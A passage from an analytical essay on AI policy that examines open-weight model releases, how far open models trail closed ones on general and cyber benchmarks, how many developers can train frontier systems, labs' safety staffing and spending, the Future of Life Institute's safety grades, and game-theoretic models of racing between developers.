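Sharing weights only with approved researchers would preserve much of the outside research that requires weights and that a refusal to publish would prevent. However, a single leak from one of these researchers would have the same effect as open release.

The larger difficulty is getting every capable developer to take part. *Beyond the Binary* itself gives an example from 2025. Anthropic had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no common standard for checking. A tiered system would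 not have delayed R1's release if DeepSeek had ignored it.

### Policy on open weights in late 2026

Both governments support open-weight models in public while trying to control how the technology spreads. In July, officials in Washington debated imposing sanctions on Chinese makers of open models, adding them to a trade blacklist and banning American cloud companies from doing business with them. They backed off for the time being after Silicon Valley protested, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. A source quoted in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described a slower approach of procurement rules, blacklist threats and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models. Since then, the September advisory and the November rule on overseas computing have moved policy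 closer to Amodei's first two measures, but there has been no comparable move toward mandatory testing.

China may restrict releases more directly. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that officials discussed limits on overseas access to the country's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July. In October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs, but that the authorities want more oversight when a company transfers a model or lets others run it on servers abroad, as open-weight release does. The registration process has not stopped open-weight releases, since DeepSeek and MiniMax had both completed registration for open release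 by 22 October.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading President Xi Jinping's July praise of openness as a final decision, because Xi called for security and control in the same speech. Companies are adjusting too. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek announced on 3 December that it would approve the release of weights separately from the launch of an online service and compare each candidate with the best open and closed models of the day. This comparison measures marginal risk against a baseline that rises with every release.

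The Chinese government's reasons have more to do with national security and keeping control of its technology than with misuse by strangers. But many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so strict export rules in China could delay the rest of the world's access to capable downloadable models more than any US measure now in force.

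## How far followers trail the leaders, and how many there are

Figures from early December 2026 give an idea of how long that delay might be. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high on a general index as each of the best open-weight models of the day. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. If Chinese companies had not released their weights, people who rely on downloadable models would have been about six months behind the leaders instead of three, unless a developer in some third country had a better open-weight model than Ergo.

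Most measurements of the lag work this way. Someone takes an open-weight model's score, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the time between them. Even the day of the measurement matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot published its weights, and the other 29 days are simply the time that had passed since. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. If record-setting open models arrive every *T* months, and each is *l* months behind on arrival, the average lag is

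*l* + *T*/2.

If followers' models are two months behind the leaders at launch, and followers set a new record of their own every four months, their average lag is four months. The lag reported in a headline about a launch can therefore be half the average over a year, and both figures can be correct.

### General ability

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of three months, or about 7 points. That was roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months, or 8 points.

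The difference between three months and four is too small to mean much. On the May version of the index, o3, released in April 2025, scores 147.3. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 reached 145.8 in July 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 reached 148.2 in January 2026. The lag is three months if Qwen3 counts as a match for o3, and nine if Kimi K2.5 was the first match. Epoch AI's confidence intervals for these scores are about ten points wide, so the index can't show which model matched o3 first.

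The other widely used general index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses it to track how far open-weight models have lagged over time. The lag was 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since been as short as 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. How quickly open-weight models seem to be catching up depends on where the chart starts. Raschka, using an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons across years, finds that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026.

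Another problem with comparisons over several years is that old tests stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* points out that the benchmarks that defined the frontier in 2023 were mostly simple questions. Nearly every recent model answers such questions well, so a fixed set of old tests would show the lag vanishing whether or not it had shrunk on harder work.

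Some abilities spread more slowly than the general indexes suggest. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

### Hacking ability

Several testers have measured the lag for hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest tasks need only a general technical background, while the hardest are meant for people with over ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

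AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack on its own. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a 32-step path through them, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. On this range, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and hadn't been the best at hacking even when it was released. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has fewer of them.

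AISI's overall estimate that followers trail by four to seven months comes from these results. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results, so they don't show how far followers trail in biology.

Kimi K3 trailed the top American models by much more in cyberattack ability than in general capability. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a joint British and American test in July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn each of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored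 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times out of ten.

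This was a quick, preliminary test, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which is the right way to compare what the models can do but overstates what an attacker could get from the public version of a closed model.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that it matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compare it to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier, because both can build complete attacks without human help. This is a looser standard than matching scores, and the researchers work at Anthropic, which sells closed models. The security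 company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models.

### Why one model gets several answers

How far GLM-5.2 appears to trail the leaders depends heavily on the test. Three sets of testers measured it within a few weeks of its release, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) supplies two of the five figures.

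| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis general index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Hacking overall (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The estimates probably differ partly because some tests are public and others are private. Questions from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can train the model on similar questions to raise its score. A follower with few customers may have more reason to do this than a leader, because it relies on good scores to get noticed. Government testers keep some of their questions private, which may help explain why CAISI's general estimate of the lag is longer than the one from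 Artificial Analysis. The two estimates also cover different subjects, so they aren't directly comparable.

Results on tests that a developer chooses itself are even less reliable. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. These figures would not have led readers to expect the ExploitBench results.

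Private testing can underestimate open-weight models. AISI ran them on other companies' servers instead of the developers' own, and a model scores lower if the host sets it up badly. AISI also made no special effort to maximize these models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Task length matters because small differences in reliability compound. In an invented example, one model gets each step of an attack right 98% of the time, another 95%, and a single mistake ends the attempt. The two perform almost equally on a one-step task, but over 32 steps the better model succeeds 52% of the time (0.98³²) and the weaker one 19% (0.95³²). Real models can often recover from mistakes, so the effect is usually milder. Still, long tasks are closer to what an attacker would want done, and I expect them to remain harder for followers.

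Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it almost four months later, so counting from the announcement would roughly double a lag of four months. Followers also hold back finished models, but apparently for less time, which was Lambert's point about Z.ai.

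The lag between publicly released models is more relevant to misuse, because attackers can use only the models available to them. For loss of control, the most capable unreleased models matter more, because a model can escape from a lab that has never released it.

### How the gap can widen while the lag stays the same

A lag in months says when followers will reach today's frontier. It doesn't say how much better the leaders' models are in the meantime. If the leaders improve by *v* points a month and the lag is *L* months, the gap in ability is about

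*v* × *L*.

Epoch AI's figures of a four-month lag and an 8-point gap imply progress of 2 points a month. In a hypothetical case, progress suddenly doubles to 4 points a month, and the follower is always exactly where the leader was four months earlier.

| Months after the speed-up | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 152 | 8 |
| 2 | 168 | 156 | 12 |
| 4 | 176 | 160 | 16 |
| 8 | 192 | 176 | 16 |

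The gap in scores doubles even though the followers stay the same length of time behind the leaders. Someone who looked only at the scores would think the followers were falling further behind.

Something like this seems to have happened with hacking in 2026. In April, AISI saw some of its largest jumps ever, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 had matched February's closed models on short tasks, and Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in July, so Kimi K3 was at most about five months behind by that measure. But the leaders scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, because those five months included the April jumps.

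The middle of AISI's range for how far followers trail the leaders fell from 8 months to 5.5. But by the same arithmetic, if the leaders' hacking ability was growing one and a half times as fast by then, the gap in ability was about the same as before (5.5 × 1.5 = 8.25).

Task length gives a more concrete scale than points. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, and that the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. When closed models can handle 12-hour tasks, open models can handle tasks of about 7 hours. If the doubling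 time fell to 2.75 months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be about 3, and open models would handle tasks of about 4 hours.

Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. At those rates, open models would overtake closed ones within 11 months, and that result seems a good reason not to extrapolate the trends that far. Mozilla promotes open models and describes its calculation as simplified.

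Faster progress could therefore help a leader that hopes to use a stronger model to police weaker ones, but it would give the water utility from the earlier example no extra time to prepare.

### How many developers train such models

People on every side of the argument say that "many" developers will soon have dangerous capability. One way to check whether "many" is accurate is to take the best public score at some date and count the developers that had reached it a year later. The table uses Epoch AI's data from May 2026 to do this for o3, released in April 2025. For each developer, it lists an early model that scored at least as high as o3.

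| Developer | Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | April 2025 | 147.3 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 149.1 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155.1 |

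At least eight organisations therefore had models at o3's level a year after its release. The dates are rough. Anthropic appears seven months after OpenAI partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell about a tenth of a point short in September. DeepSeek is not among the eight because its V3.2 also fell slightly short, scoring 146.5 in December. Its V4 Pro has since matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, which brings the count to nine, and Amazon's Ergo brings it to ten.

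A looser standard gives a somewhat larger number. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers whose open-weight systems have "formidable capabilities" in coding, reasoning and work as agents. Adding the six American companies above gives at least 13. Some of these companies are leaders, so the figure of ten followers in the earlier worked example of total risk was about right or a little high.

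Few of the developers that publish models publish good ones. Of the 324 open models that yaroslavvb tracked, only 23 beat every earlier open model. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists 18 key open-weight releases since early 2023, from eight developers. All four of the 2026 releases are from Z.ai or Moonshot.

The group has nevertheless grown. In its assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, a November 2025 model from Moonshot, CAISI noted that more and more Chinese companies were working at the open-weight frontier. Developers also need less computing power to join the group than to lead. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of Kimi K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek V3.2 each took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and its speculative figure for GPT-5 is more than ten times as high. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* describes Moonshot as competing directly with Anthropic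 and OpenAI on far fewer resources.

That price covers only the final training run, not the failed experiments that came before it or the people who knew what to try. These probably limit the number of developers more than the final run does, since the price of that run alone would seem to allow more than ten or fifteen.

### Who can run and modify them

Once the weights are public, hardware is the remaining obstacle, and it is still a serious one for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, according to scaling01. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights takes 20 chips. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to 10, still more than the usual eight in one server, and running the model takes additional memory.

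Even Moonshot lacked the computing capacity to meet demand for Kimi K3, and it stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Publishing the weights lets other companies serve the model from their own data centres.

People with less hardware can use smaller models, which trail the leaders by more. Mozilla finds that the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best one that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If that still holds, home computers will be able to run models with abilities that only the leaders' models have today by the end of next year.

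Renting a model from a hosting company is cheap and easier than running it on one's own machines. AISI estimates that one full attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with V4-Pro, and about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison. But the hosting company could in principle monitor a renter's use or cut it off. Only those who run the weights on machines they control avoid this entirely, and for the largest models they are a much smaller group than renters.

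Open models are widely used. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. In August, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, since people who want only ChatGPT don't need it.

Nobody seems to have counted the people who modify open models, though they are the ones who could remove a model's refusals or add a dangerous skill. Some are companies, such as Nous Research and Arcee AI, which retrained Meta's Llama 3 to make Hermes 2 Theta. In Mozilla's survey, 18% of respondents named difficulty with retraining or customising models as a problem, so a fair number presumably try. Most will want a model that answers customers politely or knows their company's products.

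### A broad spread or a second small group

For training, the evidence points to a second small group of well-funded laboratories. Ten to fifteen organisations is more than the three or four people usually mean by the frontier, but still few enough for a government to invite to one meeting. The group's newest member, Amazon, is one of the richest companies in the world. Even among open-weight developers, a few companies account for most of the progress and, Interconnects argues, most of the adoption.

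The ability to use AI spreads widely. Once even one of those companies releases a model, anyone who can rent a server can run it, and some time later a smaller model with similar abilities runs on ordinary hardware. The pessimists are therefore right about how many people will have a given ability, though they tend to overstate how many organisations can create it.

The risk of misuse and accidents depends on the large number of users, although a handful of decisions about publishing weights determine when that number starts to grow. The risk of losing control of a new and more capable system depends mainly on the ten to fifteen developers that can train one. But if a model a year behind the frontier could escape control, that risk would also depend on everyone who runs and modifies such models.

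The number of developers above any fixed level of capability, such as o3's, will also keep growing, even if no more than a dozen are ever near the frontier at once.

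## How safety effort is divided among developers, and how competition affects it

No AI laboratory publishes a full safety budget, so nobody can add up what the ten to fifteen developers near the frontier spend on safety. The substitutes are staff counts, company accounts that don't list safety separately, and outside experts' grades of companies' practices. All three suggest that the leading developers do more on safety than those behind them, but they differ widely on how much more.

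### Staff

The best-known count of AI safety staff appeared in a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Olson called the staffing figures "a rough estimate". According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of the column, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI reportedly had about 200 of them and xAI two or three, which would leave about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined.

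Mentat points out that the count doesn't define a safety role. A count that includes alignment research, attacks on a company's own models to find weaknesses, user moderation and policy work will be much larger than one that includes only alignment research. The number of employees is also uncertain. Epoch AI has to estimate current staff at Anthropic and OpenAI because figures come out only sporadically.

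Counts of safety staff can differ several-fold depending on how safety work is defined. A volunteer's tally from September 2025 put the technical safety staff at 15 for OpenAI, 40 for Anthropic and 30 for Google DeepMind, a total of 85. Six months later, Olson reportedly found about 370 at the same three companies. Hiring is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

In a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked nine developers how many full-time technical staff their safety teams had. Five returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on the immediate safety of its products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or research areas without saying how many people worked in them.

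Small safety teams can also change quickly. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety at xAI, left in February 2026. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who told IBTimes UK that this could discourage colleagues from raising concerns (*OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers*, 2026). Losing three people would affect a safety staff of 200 much less than xAI's, which reportedly had no more than three people in total.

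The September 2025 tally found more people working on safety outside the companies than inside them. It lists about 620 people doing technical safety work at 68 active organisations, of whom about 530 work outside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. About 490 more do policy, advocacy and similar work at 45 organisations. The combined total was about 1,100, up from an estimated 400 in 2022. The public bodies in the tally include AISI, with 50 technical staff and 25 others, the European AI Office, with 50, and CAISI, with 10.

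These figures are guesses based largely on organisations' websites. The tally lists one organisation twice, and it counts all the staff of some groups that only partly work on safety. It also misses academics who study safety without belonging to a safety organisation, which is probably the largest error.

### Money

Company accounts are firmer than staff counts, though none has a line for safety. Epoch AI has broken down the expenses of three companies, in millions of dollars:

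| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Compute for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents they had to publish when they went public in January 2026. Those for Anthropic come from press reports of its projections in late 2025, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

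Mcmurchie's post used a figure of 6% for safety's share of Anthropic's research compute. If that share held throughout 2025, Anthropic would have spent about $250 million on safety compute that year. MiniMax was spending at a rate of about $190 million a year on all research compute. If MiniMax and Z.ai also set aside 6%, they would spend about $11 million and $22 million a year on safety compute, respectively. They may spend much less, and the estimate for Anthropic could also be well off, since it multiplies two uncertain figures and leaves out salaries.

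Followers would also find the same safety work harder to afford. Suppose a thorough testing programme costs any developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of Anthropic's expenses, but about 3% of Z.ai's annualised expenses and 5% of MiniMax's. Z.ai was already spending more than $11 for every dollar it earned, while Anthropic was spending a little over $2. A follower can avoid some of the cost of testing by reusing published tests and methods.

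The largest publicly promised sum comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to OpenAI, rather than from a laboratory's own budget. In March 2026 the foundation committed to invest at least $1 billion within 12 months. "AI resilience", which covers independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research, is a core focus, but the programme also includes curing diseases. OpenAI's survey answer doesn't break down the $1 billion between the two. If a quarter went to resilience, that share would equal the rough estimate for Anthropic's safety compute, and much of it could also protect people from other developers' models.

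Job advertisements give some indication of a developer's priorities but little of how much effort it puts into safety. Epoch AI's analysis of advertisements found that sales and related work had become the largest hiring category at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Over a year, its share of open roles rose from 18% to 28% at OpenAI and from 17% to 31% at Anthropic. Companies with fast-growing revenue would be expected to hire more sales staff, and the increase doesn't show that either company cut safety hiring. Advertisements are also an imprecise measure of hiring, because one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none.

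*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* looks at what companies publish. By that measure, OpenAI does better than its reputation suggests and is improving. But Google DeepMind's figure is probably a better guide to how its researchers spend their time than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because Google DeepMind lists its papers in an index, while the other two choose which posts to feature on their websites. Even by a loose statistical standard, the differences between the three companies are barely distinguishable from chance.

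### The Summer 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades what companies do. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing for dangerous abilities, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling very advanced AI. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and added survey answers. Seven outside reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

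| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Returned the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

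Across the industry, companies were weakest in "existential safety," meaning readiness for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers doubted that the usual approaches, such as studying a model's internals or reading its written reasoning, would be enough, because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. So in their opinion, even the companies that do the most are far from doing enough.

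The index grades practices, not spending, so Anthropic's score of 2.66 doesn't mean that it spends eight times as much on safety as Mistral. A company can earn credit for a cheap whistleblower policy but not for an expensive research project it keeps secret. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure and has to take companies' statements as true. The five companies that returned the survey are also the five highest scorers. This may be partly because open companies are careful in other ways, but returning the survey is also one of the 37 indicators.

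The reviewers had no fixed weights for the indicators. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Other experts might therefore give higher grades overall, though they would need quite different priorities to reverse the relative ranking of Anthropic and xAI.

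The failing grades also span different countries and kinds of release. xAI is American and its leading models are closed, DeepSeek is Chinese and Mistral is French. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, because the businesses that download them add their own safety controls. The objection has some merit. One indicator concerns whether a company stops customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which the developer of a downloadable model can hardly do. But Z.ai also publishes weights and scored more than twice as high as Mistral, and the objection doesn't explain xAI's failing grade. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

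The gap has also widened since the previous edition in December 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept their overall grades and OpenAI slipped from C+ to C, but xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F. Meta improved slightly. The new edition added indicators on military use and past incidents, which may account for some of the change in grades.

### Why a close rival can make a leader less careful

Followers could reduce the leaders' safety work as well as doing little of their own. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the best-known model of this effect in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it.

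In the model, *n* companies race to build a transformative AI system. Company *i* has a capability *c*_i, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a level of safety *s*_i between 0 and 1. Safety slows the company down, so its score is *c*_i − *s*_i, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves every company with nothing.

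A company that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and one that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 a company doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose that every company knows the others' capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a little less than *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore raise its safety until the two are equal:

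*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

If Δ is larger than *e*, the leader can be completely safe and still win. Otherwise it is only as careful as its lead allows.

The number of companies matters because more of them make a close runner-up more likely. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and *μ*, the average gap between the best two companies is *μ*/(*n* + 1). When *μ* is no larger than *e*, the average chance of disaster is

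1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)).

A larger *μ* means that full safety costs less compared with the differences in capability between companies. Bova and colleagues give a longer formula for that case, and the two formulas produce these results:

| Companies | *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | *μ* = 4, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% | 23% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 45% |
| 10 | 91% | 82% | 65% |

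The percentages aren't forecasts, since the model assumes that a company with no safety measures is certain to cause a disaster, but the direction of the effects is informative. With full information, more competitors raise the danger whenever companies care who wins. Less burdensome safety measures and less hostility between companies both lower it, which supports Karnofsky's case for making safety measures easy to adopt.

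Newcomers reduce the leader's safety only if they are more capable than the current runner-up. Suppose that *e* is 1, the leader's capability is 0.9 and the runner-up's is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the gap between them. Adding twenty developers at 0.3 would not change that level, but adding one at 0.8 would cut it to 0.1. On this model, the many small developers that worry the pessimists don't weaken the leaders' precautions at all, and the main pressure on a leading laboratory comes from its closest competitor.

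Bova and colleagues propose reducing enmity with a "windfall clause", under which companies promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Companies then lose less when a rival wins, because the winner keeps less of the profit. If five companies in the table's first column promised half their winnings to causes they valued at 60% as much as their own profits, the chance of disaster would fall from 83% to 73%. Larger pledges can in theory remove the danger. But the version that Bova and colleagues analyse takes effect only if every competitor signs, which gets harder as the number of competitors grows.

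### When rivals can restrain each other

The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman has a single round, so nobody can respond to a rival's recklessness. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can change speed at any time.

Each firm develops AI at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race). Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster is impossible while the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate *α* and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*.

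Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, in step with safety. If both firms race instead, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If one firm is going to race regardless, the other gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α* by pacing. What profit-seeking firms do depends on how these two figures compare with the disaster rate that racing brings:

| Disaster rate from racing | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
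| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing |
| Between the two figures | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing |

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety knowledge advances at 0.9 instead, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because developers then give up little growth by keeping pace with safety. Safety research that everyone can use therefore reduces the danger directly and also lets developers show restraint while giving up less growth.

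In the middle case, whether a firm slows down depends on whether it trusts its rival to do the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the effective disaster rate is 0.9. A leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never will gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing. If both firms started level and both slowed down for a while, each would get 0.4, an outcome both would prefer but neither can bring about alone.

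Firms find it harder to trust each other when progress is hidden. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's new capability becomes visible only when it deploys a model, some time after developing it. A firm can then build a lead in secret before its rival responds. With the numbers above and a constant disaster rate of 0.9, their formulas imply that firms can sustain pacing only if this delay is shorter than about 0.61 of the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. At a disaster rate of 0.6, the limit is about 0.09. The assumption of a delay is realistic, since leading laboratories keep finished models private for months.

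Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that companies can become more dangerous when they know more about one another, while Fudenberg and Koh find that openness helps. The results differ because the first model has only one round, so a company that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting corners on safety. In the second model the contest continues, and a company that knows its rival will notice and respond has a reason not to cut corners. Visible progress is therefore most useful when companies can slow down in response and believe that others will too.

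Both models assume that the danger comes from the most advanced developer, which fits loss of control better than misuse of a follower's model. Fudenberg and Koh also include only two firms and assume that safety knowledge advances at the same speed whatever the firms spend on it. If safety has fallen far enough behind, even their cautious leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

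### What the leading companies have done

Leading developers' recent promises resemble the formula in which a company is only as careful as its lead allows. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. *Anthropic ‘Head of the Safeguards Research Team’ Resigns* quotes Anthropic's revised policy, which still promises delay when needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

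Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the index's reviewers, says in the Future of Life Institute's summary that companies now plan to release systems even when this is demonstrably unsafe. The revised policies can be read less harshly. A company could drop a promise because it now thinks the promise was badly designed, or because pausing alone would let a less careful developer take the lead. Either way, outsiders can no longer count on a leading company to stop while a rival is close.

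It is less clear that followers caused the change. On the Artificial Analysis index in July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was closer to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 than Moonshot's Kimi K3 was, so Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival would have been the same if Moonshot had not existed. A leading laboratory's closest competitors are usually other leading laboratories, so most of this pressure would probably exist without any open-weight models. A direct test would compare how long the leaders spent testing their models before and after a strong follower's release.

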